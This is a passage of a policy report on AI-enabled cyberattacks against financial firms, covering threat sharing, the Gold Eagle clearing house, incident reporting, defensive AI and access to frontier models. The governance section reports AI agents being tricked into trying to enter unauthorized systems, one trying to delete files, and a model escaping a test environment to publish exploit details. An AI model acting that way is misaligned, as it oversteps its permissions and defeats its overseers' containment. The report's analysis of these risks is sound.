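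Firms use ATT&CK, a public catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, to describe attack methods consistently. Crisanto and colleagues report that Anthropic used it to classify 13,873 actions by 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. AI developers can evidently see attack preparations that no bank would notice, which is a good reason to include developers in sharing networks. But ATT&CK does not yet cover an AI agent that runs a whole attack or chooses its own targets, the behaviour that distinguishes the most dangerous users.

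### Why firms share too little

Adrian and colleagues cite Kopp, Kaffenberger and Wilson (2017) and Kashyap and Wetherilt (2019) for the view that firms may invest less in cyber security than society needs. Information sharing has the same problem, because a bank that warns others bears the legal risk and embarrassment while most of the benefit goes to other firms, including its competitors.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. A bank discovers that intruders broke in through a remote-access product that 40 other banks use. Each of those banks faces a 5% chance of a break-in that would cost $10 million. A warning would halve that chance, saving each bank $250,000 on average, or $10 million in total.

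The bank that gives the warning would spend $50,000 on staff and lawyers. It would also face a 1% chance of a lawsuit or leak that would cost $30 million, an expected cost of $300,000. In return, it can expect better warnings from the others, which would be worth $100,000 to it.

| | Cost to the bank | Benefit to the bank | Benefit to the other banks | Does it share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal protection | $350,000 | $100,000 | $10 million | No |
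| Legal protection cuts the chance of a lawsuit or leak to 0.1% | $80,000 | $100,000 | $10 million | Yes |

Without protection, the bank does not share its warning, although the warning would be worth almost 30 times what it costs. Protection is just enough to make the bank share, and it would still stay silent if its lawyers saw more than about a 7% chance that the protection would not apply.

Industry groups reduce firms' reluctance to share warnings by hiding the sender's name and building trust through regular meetings. They cannot eliminate it, because a member that only reads the warnings benefits nearly as much as one that contributes. It is also hard to tell when a bank is withholding information, since outsiders may not know that an intrusion succeeded.

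### Legal protection in the United States

The main American remedy is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is also called CISA. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), when firms voluntarily share threat information, the Act protects them from liability, antitrust law and regulatory enforcement, and keeps the information confidential. Firms must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

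The Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and since then Congress has alternated between short renewals and lapses. The latest extension came in a temporary funding bill in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Information that a firm shared before a lapse stays protected, but its lawyers may tell it to stop sharing new information.

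On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the Act for ten years in the annual defence bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks were among the industries behind the request. The House version of the bill includes the renewal, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will support a long extension only if Congress also restricts government contact with social media companies about users' posts.

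It is unclear how much damage the uncertainty has done. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the law's status may have discouraged new organisations from starting. This suggests firms that already share intelligence worry less about liability than the business groups' letter implies. The networks most need to attract smaller banks that have never shared anything, and those banks may be more hesitant.

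Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal of the current text, which would give Congress time to update the definitions for AI. In the EU, DORA permits this kind of information sharing but does not offer comparable protection from lawsuits.

### The Gold Eagle clearing house

The newest public-private mechanism in the United States, an AI cybersecurity clearing house called Gold Eagle, deals with vulnerabilities. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, required the Treasury to form the clearing house within 30 days, and the government launched it in mid-July.

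AI tools find flaws faster than people can sort them. If 30 banks scan the same product and find the same flaw, its maker may receive 30 reports, along with others that turn out to be wrong. Gold Eagle is supposed to turn these into one reliable report:

1. AI developers, infrastructure operators and others submit the flaws they have found through VINCE, an online platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
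2. Software removes duplicates and helps check which flaws are real.
3. The clearing house ranks them by urgency.
4. The institute's coordination centre, CERT/CC, takes the selected flaws to the companies or volunteers who maintain the software.
5. Gold Eagle distributes information about patches and other remedies to government agencies and infrastructure operators.

Gold Eagle also tries to coordinate scanning so that organisations do not all search the same code. Participation is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) says it coordinates fixes but does not order companies to make them. It doesn't replace incident reporting, so a bank under attack still has to notify its regulators.

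The Treasury runs Gold Eagle with CISA and the Department of War, whose National Security Agency (NSA) has a role under the order. At the launch, the government did not name the open-source organisations and infrastructure companies involved, but SC Media reported that Anthropic was expected to take part.

There is little public evidence of results. At the launch, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that the programme's value was still unclear. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, urged the government to record a baseline, because without one nobody could later tell whether the programme had helped.

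Moussouris sees value in a clearing house that checks reports and removes duplicates before they reach software maintainers, but told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacks the analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. Most researchers will also keep reporting directly to the software's maker, so Gold Eagle will receive only a fraction of new flaws.

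Other critics think the government should not run such a body. Alex Stamos, the security chief of a company that sells AI coding security, says the private sector is already doing the job well and that any government role belongs with CISA. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security company Chainguard have launched their own schemes. Some of these critics have a commercial interest in the private alternatives, but their doubt about the Treasury is reasonable because researchers have worked with CERT/CC for decades and have no such relationship with the Treasury.

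The Treasury knows which systems banks most need to keep running. It could help rank security flaws by the payments they would interrupt, which would be more useful to banks than another vulnerability scanner.

Banks may also hesitate to contribute. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that submitting vulnerabilities could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. CISA 2015 may protect sharing, but it does not excuse a bank for leaving a flaw unfixed. If a bank reports a flaw in its own systems in May and hackers use it in July, the report is evidence that the bank knew about it. Wiley Rein suggests that firms consider contractual protection if they are unsure whether the Act covers them. A former government security chief quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* thinks participation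 could be one of the programme's biggest challenges.

Gold Eagle depends on older public services that are under strain. Banks' security tools identify flaws by their numbers in CVE, a shared catalogue that MITRE maintains. Experts at a conference in March warned that the catalogue was buckling, according to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026). Daniel told Roll Call that CISA now sends fewer alerts and that NIST adds explanatory detail to only some of the listed flaws, and he blamed both on funding and staff cuts.

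### Could hackers steal the list?

A database of serious unfixed flaws would be extremely valuable to a criminal group or a hostile state. Moussouris calls it "a juicy target for adversaries", because one break-in could yield what would otherwise require attacks on more than a thousand software projects and companies.

This has happened on a smaller scale. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had used a stolen password to read private reports in its bug database. The reports covered 53 severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had fixed most of them before the intruder saw them, but it believed the intruder had used at least one to attack Firefox users.

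The number of unfixed flaws in a database is roughly the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average days each one waits. If Gold Eagle received 100 real flaws a day and makers took 60 days to fix them, it would hold about 6,000. If they took ten days, it would hold about 1,000, and a thief would have less time to use each one. The shortage of analysts at CERT/CC is therefore a security problem, because every delay makes the database more valuable to steal.

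The government has not specified how it will protect sensitive data, SC Media reported at the launch. Moussouris's advice to start with a limited set of software and build capacity deliberately would keep the database small. Other sensible precautions would be to:

- store working exploits separately from the descriptions of flaws, on a network with no internet connection;
- let each analyst see only the cases that analyst is handling;
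- delete the technical details once the maker has confirmed a fix;
- keep only a digital fingerprint of each flaw where that is enough to recognise duplicates.

The last of these is harder than it sounds, because two people rarely describe the same flaw in the same words.

The NSA's role creates another trust problem because the agency protects American networks but also uses software flaws to spy. In 2017 someone leaked one of its exploits, EternalBlue. Criminals and states then used it in attacks around the world, including WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. Foreign researchers may reasonably want a guarantee that the agency won't exploit the flaws they report.

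The risk doesn't seem large enough to abandon the idea. Software makers already keep lists of their own unfixed flaws, and attackers with good AI models can find many flaws themselves. But an attacker who obtained a central list could skip the search and see which flaws the government considers most dangerous. Unless Gold Eagle gets flaws fixed faster, collecting them in one place mainly adds risk.

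### One attack, eight authorities

Firms must report incidents, which is difficult for an international bank because each authority has its own deadline, form and definition of a serious incident.

Suppose a euro-area bank has a subsidiary in London, a state-licensed branch in New York, and a branch in Singapore. At 08:00 on a Monday, head office time, staff discover that an intruder has stopped payments in all four places. At noon the bank classifies the incident as major under DORA. At 14:00 it concludes that the disruption at the New York branch is serious enough to report under US rules. At 10:00 on Tuesday, investigators find that the intruder has copied customers' personal data.

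| Authority | Rule | Deadline in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Within one hour of discovery | Monday 09:00 |
| UK's PRA and FCA | Immediately for serious incidents | Monday morning |
| The bank's national supervisor, which informs the ECB | DORA: within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Monday 16:00 |
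| Federal Reserve | Within 36 hours of determining that a reportable incident has occurred | Wednesday 02:00 |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours of determining that a reportable incident has occurred | Thursday 14:00 |
| The bank's national supervisor again | DORA intermediate report: within 72 hours of the first | Thursday 16:00 |
| EU and UK data protection authorities | Within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach | Friday 10:00 |

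The bank would therefore report to eight authorities in five days, counting one data protection authority in the EU and one in the UK. Singapore also expects an analysis of the cause within 14 days, and DORA requires a final report a month after the intermediate one. If the bank paid a ransom, it would have to report the payment to New York within 24 hours.

Some of these duties are light. The American 36-hour rule has no set form, and an email or phone call is enough. But the people who can answer the supervisors' questions are often also trying to restore payments. They may also have to report the same incident in different ways, because one form requires the number of customers affected and another requires the share of transactions that failed.

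In April 2025, the FSB published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a common set of definitions and data fields. A bank could enter the details of an incident once, including its cause and the services that failed, then send each financial authority the relevant parts and update them as it learned more. Computers can read the format, so staff would not have to copy answers from one form to another.

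FIRE would not change any deadline in the table, and the bank would still have to decide under each rule whether the incident was serious enough to report. Authorities can adopt all, part or none of it. Data protection authorities are outside the FSB's remit, so the bank might still have to write separate reports for them. FIRE would therefore save the bank some work, but not much unless governments also agreed on when a firm has to report.

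Comparable data may be more useful than the saved paperwork. If five banks report payment failures on the same day and all name the same supplier in the same field, a supervisor can see the connection at once instead of having to spot it in five differently worded emails. Incident reports could then reveal a correlated failure early, which is their main use in the IMF's plan.

The reporting deadlines alone are too slow for a coordinated response. Under the American rule, five banks could each wait a day and a half before telling a regulator, though most would probably phone much sooner. A faster rule might also produce many false alarms. A sensible compromise would be a very short first alert, with no penalty for being wrong, followed by the fuller report.

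Reports to supervisors also do little for other banks unless someone passes on the useful parts. On that Monday morning, the most urgent information is how the intruder got in, and FS-ISAC can send it to other banks while supervisors are still reviewing the reports. On 12 November, a US government task force discussed how to encourage companies in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

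### Responding to an attack together

A ransomware attack on ION, a company that processes derivatives trades, shows why a shared response needs more than information. The attack, on 31 January 2023, forced many brokers to process trades by hand, and the US derivatives regulator had to delay its weekly report on traders' positions. An industry association arranged calls between brokers, exchanges and regulators. After ION restored its systems, its customers still had to make sure it was safe to reconnect.

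Firms should not decide entirely alone when to reconnect to a supplier or bank that has been attacked. If each bank waits for others to go first, the attacked firm may stay cut off for days after it has recovered, but a bank that reconnects too early risks letting the intruder in. An agreed list of evidence, such as an outside investigator's confirmation that the systems are clean, would let firms reconnect at about the same time.

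In the UK, firms and authorities already prepare for such decisions through CMORG. The EU's supervisory authorities have been setting up a framework since 2024 to coordinate their responses to a large cyber incident. American banks have a mutual aid arrangement called Sheltered Harbor, in which each participating bank keeps a protected copy of its customers' account records in a standard format. If the bank cannot recover in time, another institution can use the copy to give customers basic access to their money.

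Banks also need plans with power and telecoms companies. On 8 July 2022 a faulty update at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, cut off more than 12 million customers. It also stopped Interac, the country's debit payment network, which relied on Rogers for its connections. Many of Rogers' own engineers lost their phone and internet service, which slowed the repair. An attack on a telecoms company could have the same effect.

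Adrian and colleagues want central coordination across sectors. For that, the companies would have to agree beforehand on at least a way to talk that does not depend on the failed network, the order in which to restore customers, and who can settle disputes about that order. Otherwise, a power company deciding whom to reconnect first may not know that an unremarkable building houses a payment system's backup site.

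The United States has some of this in place. Under a priority scheme, important users, including financial firms sponsored by the Federal Reserve, get their telecoms lines repaired first. Large banks and energy companies study their common risks through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk. But CISA, the agency that would normally connect the sectors, has lost staff, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the government has ended an important mechanism for collaboration and frozen many of the agency's partnerships with infrastructure operators. Gold Eagle can help these companies fix flaws before an attack, but its published functions do not include running a joint response once power or payments have stopped.

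## Can financial firms defend themselves with AI, and who gets access to it?

In May 2026 the IMF argued that defenders must work at machine speed if attackers do. Banks already use AI against fraud and intrusions, and software makers use it to find flaws in their own code. Good evidence shows that AI helps, though little of it comes from banks' security teams. The most capable models come from a few American companies, and in June a US government order cut foreign users off from two of them for almost three weeks.

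### What AI does for a bank's defenders

Adrian and colleagues list five uses of AI: detecting intrusions, stopping fraud, handling incidents, finding flaws in software, and preparing risk reports for boards and supervisors. The first four affect attacks most directly.

**Stopping fraud** is the use of AI with the clearest measured result from a bank. A case study in the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a large international bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day from payments and digital banking. Its staff built an AI agent in three months that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to block them. The bank's fraud team approves each rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20%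 in a year. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of that fall was due to the agent.

AI's success in detecting fraud may not carry over to cyber intrusions. A bank sees a lot of fraud and soon learns which alerts were right, but serious intrusions are rare, so there are few real examples for training a detection tool.

**Detecting intrusions** usually means learning what normal activity looks like and flagging departures from it, such as a payroll clerk's account copying the customer database at 3 a.m. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a tool checks 80 million events a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000, producing 800 false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 133 hours, a day's work for about 17 people. If the tool wrongly flagged only one in a million, two people could check them all.

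**Handling incidents** includes sorting alerts, isolating infected machines and deciding what to restore first. Crisanto and colleagues report that when OpenAI's test agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours rather than days. The FSB notes that fewer AI tools exist for recovery, although the IMF staff put it near the centre of their plan.

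Finding flaws is most useful before a product is released, because the developer can then fix the code without asking thousands of customers to install a patch. Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, about 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to Crisanto and colleagues. Aldasoro and colleagues report that security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold in the month after Anthropic announced the model.

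Banks and insurers will need this kind of checking more as AI writes more of their software. One large insurer in the FSB's case studies used an AI tool to write six million lines of code in 2025, far more than a small team of human reviewers could examine closely.

### Why buying a tool isn't enough

The IMF said these benefits depend on integration, governance and human oversight. Integration means connecting the tool to the bank's other systems. A tool that cannot read an old payment system's records will miss an intruder there, and one that cannot disconnect a server can only alert staff who have that access. Adrian and colleagues add that the tools need good data, and that firms and countries vary widely in how well they meet these conditions. Aldasoro and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms are most resilient when they also develop AI themselves.

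Governance matters because a security agent can itself do damage. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that a large life insurer found in testing that its AI agents could be tricked into trying to enter unauthorized systems, and that one tried to delete data files. Adrian and colleagues recount that Mythos Preview escaped from a closed test environment and, without being told to, published details of an exploit on public websites. The FSB recommends least privilege for AI agents, but this is awkward for a security agent that needs broad permissions to be able to disconnect any server.

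An AI tool that waits for human approval could act too late. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the FSB's advice on human oversight as shaped by limits on how much people can review. People may also approve an AI tool's suggestions too readily, which is known as automation bias.

A firm could reasonably let an AI tool act alone when the action is easy to reverse, such as locking an employee's account for ten minutes. A person should still decide whether to shut down the payment system.

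### Do the rules require AI?

Supervisors encourage banks to use defensive AI but generally do not require it. Crisanto and colleagues conclude that firms may not have to adopt frontier models for security, but may need to consider how AI-enabled defences fit into their plans. They also warn that AI will not make up for years of underinvestment in basic security. The UK authorities take a similar position in their joint statement, and the ECB has asked banks to use existing AI tools to look for vulnerabilities, even minor ones.

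The binding rules mostly concern results. DORA requires firms to detect unusual activity promptly and lets them use automated tools to isolate affected systems, but it doesn't require AI for either task. Its supplier rules also cover AI security services that a bank buys.

Few rules specifically restrict AI in security work. The EU's AI Act will put extra duties on high-risk uses such as credit scoring, but it excludes AI that detects financial fraud from the credit-scoring category. EU data protection law limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, which could matter when a fraud system freezes a customer's account.

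The most detailed international advice is the FSB's set of 12 voluntary sound practices. The FSB published a consultation version on 10 June 2026 and the final report on 15 October. Four practices cover governance across the organisation, and eight cover individual AI systems, from the choice of a model to its daily use. DIGIT reports that the final version has more on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

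Most of the FSB's practices aim to make a firm's own use of AI safe. Practice 11, on security, recommends in the June text that firms use AI tools to manage cyber risk "where appropriate". The FSB's examples range from software that recognises deepfakes to agents that install patches and test defences on their own. The FSB adds that avoiding AI also has risks, since a bank without it may be less able to control fraud. This is close to the IMF's position, but the FSB leaves each firm to decide how much to automate.

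### Why costs may favour attackers

*A Mythos moment?*, a July 2026 BIS Bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues, estimates how much AI adds to an attacker's costs. It assumes that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text or code that a model reads and writes. AI companies charge by the token, so the cost depends mainly on the model. The last column of the table shows each cost divided by 100.

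| Model | Cost of one full attack | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–$10,000 | $50–$100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.5 | About a fifth as much, or $1,000–$2,000 | $10–$20 |
| Cheaper models, such as Grok or DeepSeek | As little as $50–$100 | $0.50–$1 |

The estimate for Mythos is a range because the tokens a model writes, including its reasoning, cost more than those it reads.

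These figures cover the computing cost of one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Mythos Preview completed the attack on AISI's simulated company network in six of ten attempts, so each success would cost about $8,000 to $17,000 on average if every attempt used the full 100 million tokens. Breaching a well-defended bank would probably take more attempts. The low prices of the cheapest models are misleading if those models can't finish the attack.

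The economists' main argument is that AI can shift the balance towards attackers even if both sides adopt it equally fast, because a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. This argument doesn't depend on the exact figures.

For example, a hypothetical bank might have 1,000 systems that attackers can reach, each with a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw they can find and use. The chance that at least one system has such a flaw would be 63%.

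| Share of these flaws the bank removes | Chance that attackers find a way in |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Half | 39% |
| Nine-tenths | 10% |

A bank that removes half of its security flaws has done a lot of work, but attackers still have a good chance of getting in. It becomes much safer only when it removes nearly all of them.

Defenders also have to keep paying. A bank that used Mythos Preview to run ten full attacks on itself every day would spend $18 million to $37 million a year, based on the BIS economists' prices. A very large bank could afford that, but a small one could not. Aldasoro and colleagues report signs from the market that defence may need more computing power as attacks become cheaper and more frequent.

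### The case that defenders gain in the end

The ESRB has good reasons to think that AI will strengthen defences in the end. A software company can search its source code for flaws before release, while attackers usually can't see that code. Fixing a flaw protects every customer who installs the patch and deprives attackers of a method they may have spent money to develop.

Aldasoro and colleagues also point out that the features that make attacks suitable for AI help defenders too. Each step of an attack produces output that a computer can read, such as an error message, and shows at once whether it worked. A defender's model can use the same feedback to find and test a route of attack before an attacker does.

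The strongest version of this argument is that old flaws will run out. If Firefox's developers remove flaws faster than they add them, later searches should find fewer. The BIS economists leave open whether the number of fixes will fall again, because better models may keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed.

Investors' reactions don't settle whether financial firms can defend themselves with AI. Shares in several cyber security companies fell sharply after Anthropic announced Mythos, although a greater threat of cyberattacks might be expected to raise demand for their products. Many observers thought investors feared that AI would make those products obsolete. Aldasoro and colleagues mention a more hopeful explanation, that companies could do more of their own security work with AI.

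The optimistic case is probably right for browsers and other products with well-funded developers who can update them within days, but it is much weaker for a bank's 30-year-old account system. Crisanto and colleagues report that the Bank of England thinks the outcome depends on how much further the technology improves, how soon attackers get the best models, and how quickly firms find and fix flaws.

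### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

A better scanner can add to a bank's backlog of known, unfixed flaws. Suppose a bank finds and fixes 100 flaws a month. It then buys an AI scanner that finds 300 a month, and it hires enough people to fix 150. The backlog grows by 150 a month and reaches 900 after six months. The bank still benefits, because it can fix the most dangerous flaws first and isolate some of the other affected systems.

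Mythos produced a similar result on a larger scale. Crisanto and colleagues report that it found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in important software. In its first assessment, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws found by then were still unpatched. That figure dates from April, when developers had had little time to respond, but it shows how far discovery can get ahead of repair.

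Faster discovery of flaws by software makers can put slow customers at greater risk. When a company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out the flaw, and AI makes this comparison quicker. A bank that installs the patch within two days is protected, but attackers can use what they learned against one that takes six weeks.

AI can also speed up repairs by writing and testing fixes. But a bank still needs a realistic copy of its systems to check that a fix doesn't stop payments, and many older systems have no such copy. For most banks, extra money is probably better spent on testing and installing patches than on another scanner.

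### Who could use the models, and when

OpenAI was the first to set up special access for defenders. Its **Trusted Access for Cyber** program, introduced on 5 February 2026, checks the identity of security specialists and then places fewer restrictions on their legitimate work.

Anthropic was more restrictive. On 7 April, it gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos Preview through **Project Glasswing**. The 12 founding partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 50 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security, according to Adrian and colleagues.

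Computer Weekly reports that British banks got access to Mythos at the end of April. Banks in the euro area had to wait longer. On 7 May, the day of the IMF's post, OpenAI extended its programme to GPT-5.5 and offered a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained this version to refuse fewer legitimate security requests than the ordinary GPT-5.5, but did not intend it to be much more capable. The company planned to include European businesses and authorities.

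On 2 June, eight weeks after Project Glasswing launched, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to it. The new countries included Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Crisanto and colleagues name the payment messaging network Swift and the New York Stock Exchange among the organisations with access, but they name no euro-area bank.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public a week later, it also offered selected defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. Foreign users soon lost both:

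- **12 June.** Anthropic disabled both models for foreign users after a US export control directive about the gap in Fable 5's safeguards.
- **Later in June.** The US Commerce Secretary allowed 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, to use Mythos 5. This suggests that some American users had lost access too. Fable 5 remained restricted.
- **26 June.** OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, at first only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the US government.
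- **1 July.** The government lifted the directive.

Access has widened since then. For example, Anthropic has offered Mythos 5.1 to security professionals. A bank outside the United States now has three main options, each with a different weakness.

| Option | Who can use it | Main weakness for a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Public models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable | Almost anyone | Filters may block legitimate security tests |
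| Trusted access, such as OpenAI's programme or Mythos | Defenders the developer approves | The developer or the US government can withdraw it |
| Open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 | Anyone with enough computing power | Less capable than the best closed models |

The filters are an obstacle to defenders. A bank may need a working exploit to test whether a flaw is dangerous, and a filter often can't distinguish the bank's request for one from a criminal's.

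### Relying on a few foreign suppliers

The June directive showed that a foreign government can take away a bank's defensive tools even if the bank and its supplier have done nothing wrong. Australia's banking regulator, APRA, calls this "sovereign access" risk, according to Crisanto and colleagues. Adrian and colleagues are also concerned that a few countries and institutions may keep most of the access to advanced defences.

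Being left out of Project Glasswing probably harmed European banks less than it might seem, because Microsoft, Google and Apple could use Mythos to fix products that banks everywhere use. Banks without access were at the greatest disadvantage with software they had written themselves, which nobody outside the bank is likely to check. APRA has encouraged organisations with early access to share what they learn, which would reduce the gap a little.

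The harm from losing access to a model depends on what the bank uses it for. A 19-day interruption does little harm to a bank that uses the model to search its code every three months. But a bank that uses it to sort alerts day and night is exposed immediately, and attackers can read about the interruption in the news.

A second American supplier is a useful but incomplete backup. The June directive covered only Anthropic's models, so a bank could presumably have switched to GPT-5.5, but a broader directive could cover OpenAI too. An open-weight model on the bank's own computers is safer in this respect, because nobody can switch it off from abroad. Open models are some months behind the best closed ones, which probably matters little for sorting alerts but more for finding flaws before attackers with newer models do. Some supervisors may also object to Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

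The ESRB wants the EU to build its own capacity, expertise and "strategic autonomy" in this area, according to *Frontier AI risks should be addressed in EU finance supervision, watchdog warns* (Roux, 2026). A European frontier model would reduce the risk of access being cut off from abroad, but developing one would be expensive and slow. A shared European service that runs open-weight models for banks would be cheaper and could start sooner, but every bank using it would depend on the same service.

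Even with guaranteed access to AI, banks will tend to miss the same flaws if most of them check their code with the same model. The IMF's call for machine-speed defence could therefore increase the dependence on a few AI models that it warned about in May. Banks could limit this problem by using different models for important checks and keeping some human testers.

The June text of the FSB's Practice 12, which covers dependence on AI suppliers, recommends an exit strategy for the most important uses, such as another provider or a return to manual work. Manual work is a reasonable fallback for loan applications, which can wait, but not for isolating intruders within seconds. A bank that automates that job needs a second tool already installed and tested.

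## What would international cooperation add, and what would it do for poorer countries?

Banks in Nairobi and New York may depend on the same software and cloud companies. The IMF argued in May that inconsistent oversight could therefore weaken the whole financial system as AI capabilities spread between countries. In the June Note, Adrian and colleagues asked for common approaches so that resilience "does not depend on the weakest-link jurisdiction". They think emerging market and developing economies are especially exposed because these countries use much the same technology as rich ones but have fewer specialists and less access to defensive AI.

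Poorly defended countries will probably suffer more from AI-enabled attacks, and their weakness may also endanger other countries, depending on the kind of attack.

### Which harms cross borders?

Some cyberattacks seriously harm the country they hit but are barely noticeable elsewhere. In December 2023, an attack on the Central Bank of Lesotho disrupted the national payment system and prevented domestic banks from making transactions, according to the IMF's April 2024 blog post *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability*.

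Other attacks cross several borders but leave most of the loss in one country. In February 2016, hackers who had broken into the computer systems of Bangladesh's central bank sent false payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held some of the country's reserves. They asked for almost $1 billion and got $81 million, which they moved through a bank and casinos in the Philippines. Bangladesh, whose central bank had weak defences, bore most of the loss.

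The NotPetya attack is a clear example of the weakest-link problem the IMF describes. In June 2017 attackers hid malicious code in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. The code spread from the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies to their networks around the world and shut down much of the shipping company Maersk. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

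The table gives a rough judgement of how far better defences in the weakest country would help others.

| Harm | Who suffers | Would better defences in the weakest country help others? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a national payment system | Mostly people and firms in that country | Only a little |
| False payment orders | Usually the bank whose account the thieves empty | Somewhat, since the money passes through banks elsewhere |
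| Intrusion that spreads within an international company | Its offices in many countries | A lot, unless the company seals off its local offices |
| Flaw in software used worldwide | Firms everywhere | Only a little, since everyone already has the flaw |
| Failure of a global cloud or AI company | Its customers everywhere | Only a little, since most of these companies are in rich countries |

The last two rows list the correlated failures that worry the IMF most. These rows suggest that poorer countries depend more on good oversight in the United States and Europe than the other way round.

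One poorly protected subsidiary can endanger a whole bank if an intruder there can reach head office. Suppose an international bank has ten subsidiaries, all connected to head office in this way. Nine each have a 1% chance of a break-in during the year, while the tenth, in a country with weak supervision, has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is 17.8%.

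| What changes | Chance that an intruder can reach head office |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8% |
| Halve the risk at the nine stronger subsidiaries | 14.0% |
| Halve the risk at the weakest subsidiary | 13.2% |
| Close the route from the weakest subsidiary to head office | 8.6% |

Helping the weakest subsidiary protects head office slightly more than making the same improvement at all nine others. Closing the route protects head office even more, and the bank can do it without any foreign government's help, but it does nothing for the weakest subsidiary's own customers. Rich countries can therefore protect themselves fairly well by isolating weak partners, but this would leave poorer countries worse off.

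AI may also make small banks more attractive targets. If an attack takes $50,000 of skilled work and is likely to bring in $20,000, a criminal will leave the bank alone. Once AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same bank is worth attacking.

### Who coordinates what

Several international bodies work on cyber risk in finance, and their membership overlaps a good deal.

| Body | Who belongs to it | What it does on AI and cyber risk |
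|---|---|---|
| FSB | Financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and international bodies | Coordinates national authorities and publishes recommendations |
| Basel Committee | Central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Writes standards and guidance for banks |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group | Financial authorities of the G7 countries | Advises G7 finance ministers and central bank governors, and runs exercises |
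| G20 finance ministers and central bank governors | The largest economies | Agree on priorities and ask the FSB and others for work |
| IMF | 191 countries | Reviews countries' financial systems, gives advice and trains officials |

The FSB has the broadest role in setting policy. Adrian and colleagues report that its 2026 programme includes peer reviews of national cyber frameworks and updated principles for cyber resilience. But The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* points out that the FSB cannot compel anyone.

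Few poorer countries are members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB reaches about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups, and has asked Ayman Al-Sayari, governor of the Saudi central bank, to advise on making more use of them (FSB, 2026). But about half of the IMF's members are in neither the FSB nor its regional groups. The IMF can probably add the most in those countries, because it already sends staff to them.

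The G7 group considered AI before Mythos existed. Its September 2025 *Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* warned that AI could help attackers write exploits and that an incident at a widely used AI provider could affect many financial institutions (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025). The statement suggested questions for firms, such as whether their response plans allow for AI-enhanced attacks, and encouraged authorities to build their own expertise. It explicitly set no guidance or regulatory expectations.

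The group's exercises may be more useful than its papers. In April 2024, finance ministries, central banks, supervisors and firms from the G7 practised their response to a large cyberattack on the financial systems of all seven countries. Officials learn from such exercises whom to call and what their counterparts can legally tell them. Most EMDEs hold no similar exercises with the countries where their main technology suppliers are based.

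### The FSB chair's letter to the G20

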